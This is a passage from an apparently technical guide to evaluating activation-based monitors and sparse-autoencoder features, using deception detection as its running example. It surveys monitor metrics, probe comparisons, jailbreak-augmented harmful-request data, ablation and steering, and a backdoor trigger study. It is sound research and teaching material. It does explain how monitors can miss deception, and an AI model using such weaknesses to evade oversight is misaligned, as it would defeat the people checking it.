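A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. Average precision summarises the curve by taking the precision at the highest threshold that catches each positive example, then averaging these values. For the eight replies above, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/8, which average to 0.81. Replacing each honest reply with 100 copies leaves the AUC at 0.78, but the precisions become 1, 1, 3/103 and 4/404, and the average precision falls to 0.51.

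A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so the same value can be good on one test set and worthless on another. In a study of monitors for self-driving cars, discussed below, one monitor had an average precision of 0.312 for a failure that occurred in 31.4% of cases, which is no better than chance. Another had an average precision of only 0.229, but this was better than chance because the failure it was meant to detect occurred in 12.8% of cases.

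When people can review only a fixed number of alarms, recall at a fixed false positive rate is easier to use. An operator who can review about 100 false alarms per 100,000 requests needs recall at a 0.1% false positive rate. Papers often report it at 10%, which would mean 9,990 false alarms in the worked case. Even at 10%, recall can be much worse than the AUC suggests. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested monitors that predict which families of physics questions expose a language model's reliance on shortcuts. One monitor that used no activations had an AUC of 0.70 but missed 86% of the positives at a 10% false positive rate. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe that learned which tokens to weight came close to a mean-pooling probe on AUC in one transfer test, but its recall at a 10% false positive rate was clearly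 lower.

Measuring a low false positive rate takes many negatives. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n negatives, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n. With 200 negatives, the limit is 1.5%, which would allow about 1,500 false alarms in the worked case. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms, and those negatives should resemble real traffic.

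### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 20% of the texts scored at 20% are positive. A feature value such as 3.1 isn't a probability, so the evaluator has to use labelled data to fit a curve, usually a logistic one, that converts feature values into probabilities, and then check the curve on fresh data. A common check is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of positives in each bin.

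A monitor can rank examples better than other monitors and still be worse calibrated. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the monitor that combined activations with other measurements had the highest AUC and average precision of those tested, but also the highest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.171. A simpler monitor fitted to the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions had an ECE of 0.091.

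Calibrated probabilities also become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose the evaluator fits the calibration curve on a balanced test set, and it gives a text a 90% probability of being positive, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one request in a thousand is positive, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. This correction assumes that positives in traffic resemble positives in the test set, and that the same holds for negatives. The evaluator needs to check this separately.

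A probability of 0.9% may still justify an alarm. If missing a positive is 200 times as bad as reviewing a negative, review is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. An operator can rely on this threshold only if the scores are calibrated.

### When a pooled AUC comes from differences between groups

All the measures so far treat the test set as a single population. If it contains groups with different base rates, a monitor can score well by detecting the group. Suppose a test set has 100 finance conversations, 80 of them deceptive, and 100 travel conversations, 20 of them deceptive. A feature is 1 on every finance conversation and 0 on every travel conversation.

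A random positive comes from finance with probability 0.8, and a random negative comes from travel with probability 0.8, so the positive scores higher in 64% of pairs. Another 32% are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 0.80. Within either department, every conversation has the same score and the AUC is 0.5. The feature would help an operator decide which department to look at, but not which conversations to look at within it.

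Matching the positives and negatives on topic removes this effect from a test set. When the data come from real traffic and can't be matched, the evaluator can compute the AUC within each group and report those values next to the pooled one. Pooling can also make a good monitor look worse. If a feature separates deceptive from honest text in both English and Japanese but activates more strongly on Japanese text in general, the pooled AUC may be lower than the AUC in either language.

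### An audit of monitors for self-driving cars

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found such a group effect in a real system. The paper studied VAD, a neural network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and LaneSegNet, which draws a map of the lanes from camera images. Its monitors were small supervised networks that read the internal activations of one of these systems and predicted when that system's output would be wrong. These monitors did not use SAE features, but the audit's controls apply to any monitor that reads activations.

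One VAD monitor predicted, with an AUC of 0.910, whether the planned path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. Most of that performance came from distinguishing turns from straight driving. Errors this large are rare on straight roads and common in turns, and a monitor given only the driving command, such as "turn left", had an AUC of 0.795. Within strongly curved paths, where most of the errors occur, every monitor was close to chance.

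The audit mainly tested whether reading activations adds anything to what an operator can already observe. For LaneSegNet, the comparison monitor received only the predicted lanes. For VAD, it received the planned path, the driving command and the car's own state, such as its motion. The researchers then gave the same type of monitor the activations as well as this observable information, and tested it on the same cases.

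| Failure to predict | AUC, activations only | AUC, observable information only | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lane position off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Final heading off by more than 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

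Adding activations never produced a statistically clear improvement. The path and heading errors are computed from the planned path, which was an input to the comparison monitor, so those tests may favour that monitor. This concern applies less to the boundary test, because its labels depend on a road map that the monitor did not have. It also applies less to a test of whether the car would pass within a metre of another road user, where activations scored 0.705 and observable information scored 0.703.

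Whether activations looked valuable depended on the baseline. When failure meant either a large path error or a collision, activations scored 0.844. They beat a baseline using the car's state and the command (0.753) and one using the planned path and the command (0.815), but not one using the state, path and command together (0.900).

The results don't rule out a small benefit. For LaneSegNet, the 95% interval for the change in AUC was −0.035 to +0.008 in the main comparison and −0.016 to +0.027 across five training runs. The monitors were also deliberately simple, and Advani and colleagues note that a more expressive one might extract more information from the activations.

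For a deception feature, the corresponding baseline is a classifier that reads the conversation, along with the model's written reasoning if the operator has it. The evaluator should add the feature to that classifier and measure the change in recall at the intended false positive rate. The code-security work suggests that activations can sometimes reveal more than the model's answers. Probes on the five models had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on new code, while the same models were right only 49% to 52% of the time when asked directly whether the code was vulnerable. But asking the model is a weaker baseline than training a classifier on the code, so this comparison doesn't establish whether activations are needed.

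### SAE features against supervised probes

An operator who decides to monitor activations still has to choose between SAE features and a linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token and trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose means differed most between the yes and no examples. They compared this with methods trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

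The researchers tested whether having SAE probes as an option would help a practitioner. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best conventional method and recorded its test AUC, then repeated the process with SAE probes included among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly.

That was unsurprising because an SAE discards some information and a supervised probe has enough labels to learn from. The researchers had expected SAEs to help when labels were scarce or unreliable, so they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50%. On average, SAE probes did not help in any of these conditions. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B.

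SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the surrounding prompts into French. The feature didn't fire at all on the French translation of the phrase itself. Its description was "mentions of living rooms", with no reference to language.

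The comparison also depended on how the probes combined tokens. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the conventional methods on 2.2% of tasks. Using each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the conventional methods still used only one token. When the researchers added attention probes, which also use the whole text, to the conventional methods, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that early advantages for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they built stronger baselines. Some apparent wins on noisy data also disappeared when they chose methods by validation score instead of taking the best test score.

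The study did find one advantage of sparse features. A single feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. Many of its apparent mistakes were on sentences that the dataset had mislabelled, according to a majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. This is one dataset, and the vote is an imperfect standard, but the result suggests that a feature not trained on the labels could be useful when some of them are wrong.

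### Google DeepMind's results on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar findings in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They tested a task closer to that of a real monitor, detecting whether a user's request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had harmful intent. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They also created harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and types of harmful-looking but harmless requests from those in training.

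A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the shifted test. Single SAE features did much worse. With a moderate number of features, SAE probes were nearly perfect on data like the training data but clearly worse on the shifted test. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they thought a classifier using a few meaningful features would pick up fewer accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

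Part of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction error. Training a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones lowered its AUC by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the shifted test. An evaluator who tested only on familiar data would hardly have noticed that the SAE was discarding useful information.

The rule for combining tokens mattered less here. Taking the maximum across tokens worked best, but using just the token that ends the user's message worked about as well, probably because the model collects information about the request there.

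SAEs did help the researchers find faults in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. They still made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this project and negative results from other groups.

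### Replies and later evidence

Sam Marks, who had worked on editing classifiers by removing SAE features, disputed what the DeepMind experiment tested. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not give probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the feature descriptions and exclude irrelevant features before training. The DeepMind side replied that a large gap still implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

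Another commenter objected that the task began with a human definition of harm. The model might represent a slightly different concept, and an SAE feature could track that concept accurately but still fail the test. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way to study models, but it doesn't help much when choosing a monitor, which needs to catch requests that meet the operator's definition.

Synthetic data avoid the problem of mismatched definitions because the researchers know the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a logistic regression probe recovered these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. SAEs that allowed more active features had higher recall but lower precision. Mismatched definitions can't explain the gap between the probe and the SAEs here, although artificial activations may be easier for a linear probe than real ones.

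Newer SAE designs have not changed the result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat earlier ones on SAEBench's probing tests but improved only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new training objective on 113 labelled tasks and found no gain for probes using up to five features. In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' linear probe predicted large errors in the estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed their validation criteria for that task. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review that includes AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, but note that these comparisons don't measure how useful SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody had thought to label.

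The evidence on unfamiliar data is less consistent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could tell answerable from unanswerable questions. Probes on the raw activations outperformed SAE features on the kind of data they were trained on, but the performance of both varied widely on other datasets.

The clearest result in favour of SAEs comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a monitor for personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to the shopping company's AI agents. Because of privacy rules, the team had to train classifiers on synthetic messages and then apply them to real ones, in English and Japanese. Classifiers on SAE features lost less recall on the real messages than classifiers on raw activations, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed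 the SAE classifiers.

Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier work. The shift from training to real data may have been larger, the SAE's dictionary was smaller relative to the model's activations, much of the text was Japanese, and the monitor had to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts. On English-only data that resembled the training set, the SAE classifiers had no advantage. The deployed monitor also combined many features in a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, so its success is not evidence that any one feature would work alone. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the monitor at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information, and beat it when partial matches counted.

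## Measuring what happens when a feature is removed or amplified

Detection tests only read the model's activations. To learn whether a feature affects behaviour, an evaluator has to change the feature's value while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unedited run. If the two runs also differ in some other way, a feature that has no effect on the output can appear to have a large one.

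### The interventions as formulas

The common interventions all add some multiple of the feature's decoder direction dᵢ to the activation h. The evaluator runs the model up to the SAE's layer, encodes h to get the feature's value fᵢ, adds the chosen multiple of dᵢ to h, and runs the remaining layers as usual. If the outcome being measured is generated text, the evaluator repeats these steps for every new token.

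| Intervention | Change to h | Token where fᵢ = 4 | Token where fᵢ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −fᵢdᵢ | −4dᵢ | none |
| Mean ablation, reference mean 0.5 | (0.5 − fᵢ)dᵢ | −3.5dᵢ | +0.5dᵢ |
| Scaling by one half | −0.5fᵢdᵢ | −2dᵢ | none |
| Clamping at 10 | (10 − fᵢ)dᵢ | +6dᵢ | +10dᵢ |
| Steering with coefficient 3 | 3dᵢ | +3dᵢ | +3dᵢ |
| Swapping in a value of 1 from another prompt | (1 − fᵢ)dᵢ | −3dᵢ | +1dᵢ |

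Zero ablation changes only the tokens where the feature is active, so it measures what the feature contributes to the model's processing of the given text. Steering and clamping also add the concept where it was absent, so they measure how later layers respond to it.

Mean ablation suits a feature that is active on most text, because zero would be an unusual value for it. The reference mean should come from text without the concept. If the evaluator averages over deceptive replies, ablation sets the feature to its typical value for deceptive text.

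Swapping features requires a matched pair of prompts. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". A second prompt might have a different name in Mary's place. They subtracted some of the features active on the first prompt, added some of those active on the second, and compared the effect with that of replacing the whole activation with the one from the second prompt. An evaluator could do the same with a matched pair of honest and deceptive replies.

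The result also depends on which tokens the intervention covers. Zeroing a feature only at the last token leaves its values on earlier tokens, where later attention modules can still use them. If the output doesn't change, the model may have relied on those earlier values.

Ablation can also understate a feature's role if the concept is split over several features, because the others may sustain the behaviour. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, used steering in both directions instead. But steering pushes activations outside their normal range, and the study set the steering strength by convention, so it relied only on the direction and consistency of the effects. An evaluator who wants to suppress a behaviour would do better to ablate the whole group of features, since the others have to be dealt with anyway.

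### Treating the reconstruction error alike in both runs

The formulas in the table add a change to the original h, so the reconstruction error e stays in place. Zeroing the feature, decoding the remaining features and replacing h with the result would remove e as well as the feature.

Suppose a model deceives on 40% of a set of prompts. When the evaluator replaces its activations with the SAE's reconstructions, leaving every feature intact, the rate falls to 33%. Zeroing the deception feature in those reconstructions lowers it to 32%. The edited run is 8 points below the original model, but 7 of those points come from losing the reconstruction error e.

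The evaluator can fix this by keeping e in both runs or by leaving it out of both. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of a vision model, keeps e in both by decoding the features before and after the edit and adding only the difference to h, so the error cancels. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* leaves e out of both runs for its main measurements, but keeps it when testing how well the model does a task.

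These two methods can disagree because e may contain part of the concept and later layers don't respond linearly. In the earlier example with three concepts in a plane, the deception component ended up entirely in e when Japan was also present. Leaving e out of both runs would have removed deception from the baseline too. An operator who plans to suppress a feature in an otherwise normal model should therefore keep e in both runs.

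Makelov and colleagues also describe a way to measure how much the reconstruction error contributes. They replace each activation with the average reconstruction plus that activation's own error, which removes everything the SAE captured about that particular activation. If the model can still do the task, the error contains enough information to do it, and editing features is unlikely to stop the behaviour.

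### Choosing an outcome

The most sensitive outcome is usually a change in logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Makelov and colleagues used the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names because it detects components that consistently push the model towards an answer without determining it. If a model is choosing between two answers and ablation lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, the probability of the preferred answer falls from 95% to 73%.

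The share of answers flipped would not reflect this change, since the model still gives the same answer, but it would count a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 as a complete reversal. Flips also need to be counted separately in each direction. If ablation turns 12 deceptive answers honest and 10 honest answers deceptive, 22 answers have flipped, but the number of deceptive answers has fallen by only two.

An operator usually cares most about how often the behaviour occurs in generated text, which is also the noisiest outcome. With 100 prompts and a deception rate near 40%, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 7 points, so a drop of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Using 400 prompts reduces the standard error to about 3.5 points, and using the same prompts in both runs usually reduces it further.

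The classifier that labels the text adds error to the measurement. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Judged against an independent judge's labels for 160 replies, the search caught 46 of 80 refusals and wrongly flagged one of the 80 other replies. If those error rates held at every steering strength, a 10-point rise in the measured refusal rate would correspond to a true rise of nearly 18 points. But agreement with the judge fell to 50% at the highest strength, where much of the text was incoherent.

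### Random features, equal edits and coherent text

Damaging a model in almost any way can make it worse at a task, so an evaluator has to show that removing the chosen features does more harm than removing others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* includes a good example. The researchers selected features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of the examples of a task, then zeroed them together at the last token of the prompt. As controls, they removed 20 other sets of the same size, matched on how often and how strongly the features fired. These are the results for a TopK SAE:

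| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them (%) | Accuracy without random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word from earlier in the prompt | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Give the label tied to certain words | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Apply a rule about invented words | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

The test used only examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Removing random features also lowered accuracy, but removing the chosen features lowered it more in every row, and in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design. The gap was sometimes small. For a ReLU SAE on the copying task, accuracy was 95.7% without the chosen features and 98.3% without random ones. The researchers note that the results don't show that every feature in a set is necessary.

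Matching features on their activity doesn't guarantee edits of equal size, because the decoder directions in a set may reinforce or cancel each other. A second control is therefore a random direction, scaled to change h by the same length. A harder comparison is an equally large edit along a supervised probe's direction.

Dividing each effect by the size of its edit is a poor substitute for comparing edits of the same size. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), the output typically changed little until an edit reached a certain size, then changed more steeply. If doubling an edit takes it past that point, the effect can much more than double. This may be partly why Noël's comparison of trained and random features reversed when he divided by edit size.

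A large edit can also reduce deception by making the text incoherent. Khan and colleagues discarded a steered reply if it had fewer than five tokens, if one token repeated more than 15 times in a row, or if the unsteered model assigned the text a very low probability. At layer 20, these filters removed about 24% of the results.

Discarding broken replies can create an apparent effect. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are deceptive, and the edit turns 25 of those 40 into gibberish but leaves the rest unchanged. Of the 75 coherent replies, 15 are deceptive, so the measured rate falls from 40% to 20% although no deceptive reply became honest. The evaluator should report the share of broken replies alongside the rate of the behaviour.

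### Editing the probe's input instead of the model

Some experiments described as feature ablation never rerun the language model. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that can call external tools such as a data service. Before each step, the monitor averages the model's activations over the last 32 tokens, encodes the averages with SAEs and gives the features to a linear probe, which predicts whether the step requires a tool. The probe was right on 75.3% of test steps for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

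To test which features mattered, Tatsat and Shater set the top-ranked ones to zero and ran the probe again on 10 steps per model.

| Model | Features zeroed | Predictions flipped | Average change in predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 0 of 10 | 0.058 |
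| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

This experiment can show which features a warning depends on. That helps people review the warning or check whether the monitor has learned a shortcut. For example, several of the probe's top features respond to numbers and formal language, so the probe may partly be detecting the wording of the task.

The experiment can't show whether those features affect the agent's decision to call a tool, because the agent's activations and behavior never change. The result follows from the probe's weights alone. If a feature has the value 2.5 and a weight of 0.8, zeroing it lowers the probe's log-odds by 2. That would lower a predicted probability from 73% to 27% and flip the prediction.

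Tatsat and Shater describe their results as evidence about the monitor and leave tests on the model's actions to future work. They also suggest that GPT-OSS has a more concentrated signal than Gemma, but this difference may come from the probes. They fitted the GPT-OSS probe with lasso, which tends to concentrate weight on a few features, and the Gemma probe with elastic net, which tends to share weight among correlated features. The Gemma probe also used 2,000 features, compared with 200 for GPT-OSS.

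To test the agent, the researchers would subtract fᵢdᵢ from its activations as it runs, let it choose its next action, and count tool calls. They would first have to decide which tokens to edit, because the monitor's features come from an average over 32 tokens that never occurs as an activation inside the model.

### Attribution as a cheap estimate

Ablating features one at a time is slow. If 500 features are active somewhere in each of 200 prompts, it takes 100,000 reruns. Attribution estimates all of these effects with one backward pass per prompt. A backward pass computes the gradient g of an outcome F, such as a logit difference, which describes how F would respond to a tiny change in each number in h. The estimated effect of adding a change Δ is then

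estimated change in F = Δ · g

For zero ablation, Δ is −fᵢdᵢ, so the estimate is −fᵢ(dᵢ · g), summed over the edited tokens. Suppose a feature has the value 4 on one token, where dᵢ · g is 0.3, and the value 1 on another, where dᵢ · g is −0.2. The estimate is −1.2 + 0.2 = −1.0. The same gradient can be used for every feature and for steering, where Δ is αdᵢ. *SAGE* (2024) explains that estimating a swap also requires running the second prompt to get its feature values.

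Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested these estimates on four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming a country's capital. For small steering steps, the estimates matched the true effects almost exactly. For steps scaled to a feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, the true effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half. For ablations that had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases.

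In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient had predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, but it is consistent with their broader results. On new prompts, ablating features chosen by attribution had larger average effects than ablating features chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task. The paper also proves that association scores do not in general determine the effect of an intervention.

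A first-order estimate can fail when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the slope along the rest of the path. Suppose the probability of deception is a logistic function of a score, and the score is 8, with the feature contributing 10. The probability is 99.97%, where the curve is so flat that attribution predicts a drop of only 0.3 percentage points if the feature is removed. Removing it actually lowers the score to −2 and the probability to 12%, a drop of 88 points. Using the score as the outcome solves the problem in this case. When later layers are also saturated, a common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the original and edited activations.

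Attribution also fails when researchers use it to predict changes in the features of a second SAE later in the model. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A standard attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active, but zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 74% of the true change. Adding the predicted changes to every feature's score and choosing the top k again reduced the error to 12%.

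The correction did not help predict behaviour, though. When Li put the predicted features back into the model, the corrected version was worse at predicting the model's preference for the right verb form. Features entering or leaving the top k changed the activation more than the model did. An evaluator interested in behaviour can avoid the second SAE by taking the gradient of the output directly, in which case the cutoff affects only the size of the edit.

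Attribution can also divide a steering effect among features. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) multiplies how much steering changes each feature at a later layer by how much that feature changes the output. The products add up to the whole effect only if the reconstruction errors at that layer are included, so a list of features alone may omit part of how steering affects the output.

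Even a large attribution needs to be checked by intervening on the feature. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used attribution to look for features behind a hidden trigger that made a model answer in French. Steering with any one of three features produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three raised the rate of French answers on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using high attributions to shortlist features for ablation or swapping, and an evaluator with thousands of features should do the same.

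### Why an average effect can mislead

If removing a feature lowers the logit of a deceptive answer by 2 on half the prompts and raises it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the feature matters on every prompt. An average drop of 0.1 could come from a drop of 5 on 2% of the prompts and no change on the rest. The evaluator should therefore report the spread of effects and give separate results for the prompts where the feature was active.

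The effects can also differ in which tokens they make more likely. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure this. The researchers used SAEs with about 65,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they collected up to 64 contexts in which it was active and ran the rest of the model twice per context, once on the full reconstruction and once with the feature zeroed. Subtracting the full-reconstruction logits from the zeroed-feature logits gives one vector per context, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

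FEGA scales these vectors to length one and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. An average near 1 means that removing the feature has the same kind of effect across contexts. A low average can have several causes. For example, if two effects point along a direction u and two along −u, all four lie on one line, but the average is −1/3 because two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have −1. FEGA therefore also tests for a shared line, for a few distinct directions, and for a space of a few dimensions that contains most of the variation. It requires at least eight contexts with a measurable effect.

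The researchers compared two groups of features. **Value-like** features relate to stable facts, such as which country a city is in. The researchers found these by searching for a small set of features that, when swapped, changes the country the model assigns to a city but not the city's other attributes. **Pointer-like** features relate to operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, and came from the tasks in the ablation table above.

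| SAE design | Value-like features with enough data | One shared direction | A few shared dimensions | No clear structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

The few features missing from the rows lay on one line with opposite signs or formed distinct clusters. Overall, only 25 of 10,632 value-like features (0.2%) had effects in one shared direction. Of the 239 pointer-like cases, three did, three more had effects within a few dimensions, and the rest had no clear structure.

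The proportions depend on the thresholds the researchers chose, and their groups are rough. The method selected 12,900 ReLU features as value-like, a fifth of the dictionary, so many of them probably have little to do with countries.

A feature can also be useful for suppression without having a shared direction. Removing a copying feature might lower the logit of "apple" in one context and "car" in another. FEGA would find no shared direction, but in both cases the model would be less likely to copy the right word. The same pointer-like features caused the large losses of accuracy in the ablation test. A small set of features can therefore be important for a behaviour even if its effect on the logits varies with context. For deception, the evaluator should measure whether removal consistently reduces deceptive answers, whatever words they contain.

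### How much steering a feature needs

A steering result depends on the coefficient, so testing a single value can make a feature look inactive or make the text incoherent. Khan and colleagues instead generated replies to 100 safety-related prompts at coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. They defined a feature's dose as the lowest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They had selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral ones, and in most cases had also discarded some that had little effect on the output.

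| Model and layer | Features tested | Threshold not reached | Median dose of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | 5 |

These results are for dictionaries of about 16,000 features in Gemma and 131,000 in Llama. The medians exclude features that never reached the threshold. This matters most at layer 36, where 46 of 100 features were excluded. The median for all 100 would be close to the highest dose that any of the other 54 needed to reach the threshold.

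The same coefficient can also be a much stronger intervention at one layer than at another. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the text broke down so often that the researchers excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute this to the larger activations there (about 188, compared with 75 at layer 22), which made each coefficient about 2.5 times as strong. Intervention strengths are easier to compare when expressed as a fraction of the activation's usual length.

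Khan and colleagues tried to predict the dose each feature would need before steering it. Features whose decoder directions were close to those of many other features tended to need a smaller dose, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model and −0.29 at layer 20 of the 2B model. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation disappeared among the features that responded to steering at all.

They argue that the pattern arises because steering also activates neighbouring features. If two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 3 units of one also adds 1.5 units along the other. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the refusal-related features. A low dose could therefore reflect the combined effect of a group of features and be weak evidence about the one being steered.

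The study's controls tested the correlation between geometry and dose. They did not include steering with random directions of equal size, so some of the increase in refusals could be a general response to disturbing the model. The researchers also left side effects and suppression to future work.

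## Why AUC can stay high while the intervention effect weakens

A feature can rank every positive example above every negative one, yet removing it may barely change the model's output. Its values may be too small to affect the output, or the output may respond only weakly to its direction. Another part of the model may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. The feature may also only correlate with whatever causes the behaviour. Each case produces a high AUC and a weak ablation effect, so further tests are needed to distinguish them.

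### AUC ignores the size of a feature's values

AUC depends only on how the examples rank. The effect of an ablation also depends on how large the feature's values are and how strongly the output responds to them. To first order, zeroing a feature with value f changes the output by

−f × s

where s is the slope of the output along the feature's decoder direction, written d · g in the attribution formula.

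Suppose a deception feature has the values 8, 6, 5 and 3 on four deceptive replies and 0, 0, 1 and 2 on four honest ones. Every deceptive reply scores higher than every honest one, so the AUC is 1. Let the output be the logit difference between a deceptive and an honest answer, and suppose it rises by 0.2 for each unit of the feature. Zeroing the feature then lowers the difference by 1.6, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6 on the deceptive replies, an average of 1.1. If the deceptive answer started one logit ahead, a drop of 1.1 would lower its probability from 73% to about 48%.

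Now divide all eight values by ten. The ranking is the same, so the AUC is still 1, but the average drop is only 0.11 and the probability falls only to 71%. Other changes also move one measure without moving the other:

| Change to the example | AUC | Average drop on deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1 |
| All values divided by ten | 1 | 0.11 |
| Slope divided by ten | 1 | 0.11 |
| Slope of −0.2 instead of 0.2 | 1 | −1.1 (a rise) |
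| Two honest replies raised from 1 and 2 to 7 | 0.63 | 1.1 |

The second row assumes that the decoder direction keeps its length. Dividing the values by ten and making the direction ten times as long would leave the edit to the activation unchanged.

After fine-tuning, a model may write a concept into the residual stream more weakly. The slope can also fall when the whole activation grows, because later layers normalise the activation before using it. If the activation doubles in length, an edit of fixed size changes the normalised vector about half as much.

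A monitor can also stop working while its AUC stays the same. An alarm threshold of 2.5 catches all four deceptive replies on the original scale, but none after the values shrink tenfold. An operator who updates the model therefore has to recheck the threshold, even if the AUC hasn't changed.

### Two features that carry the same information

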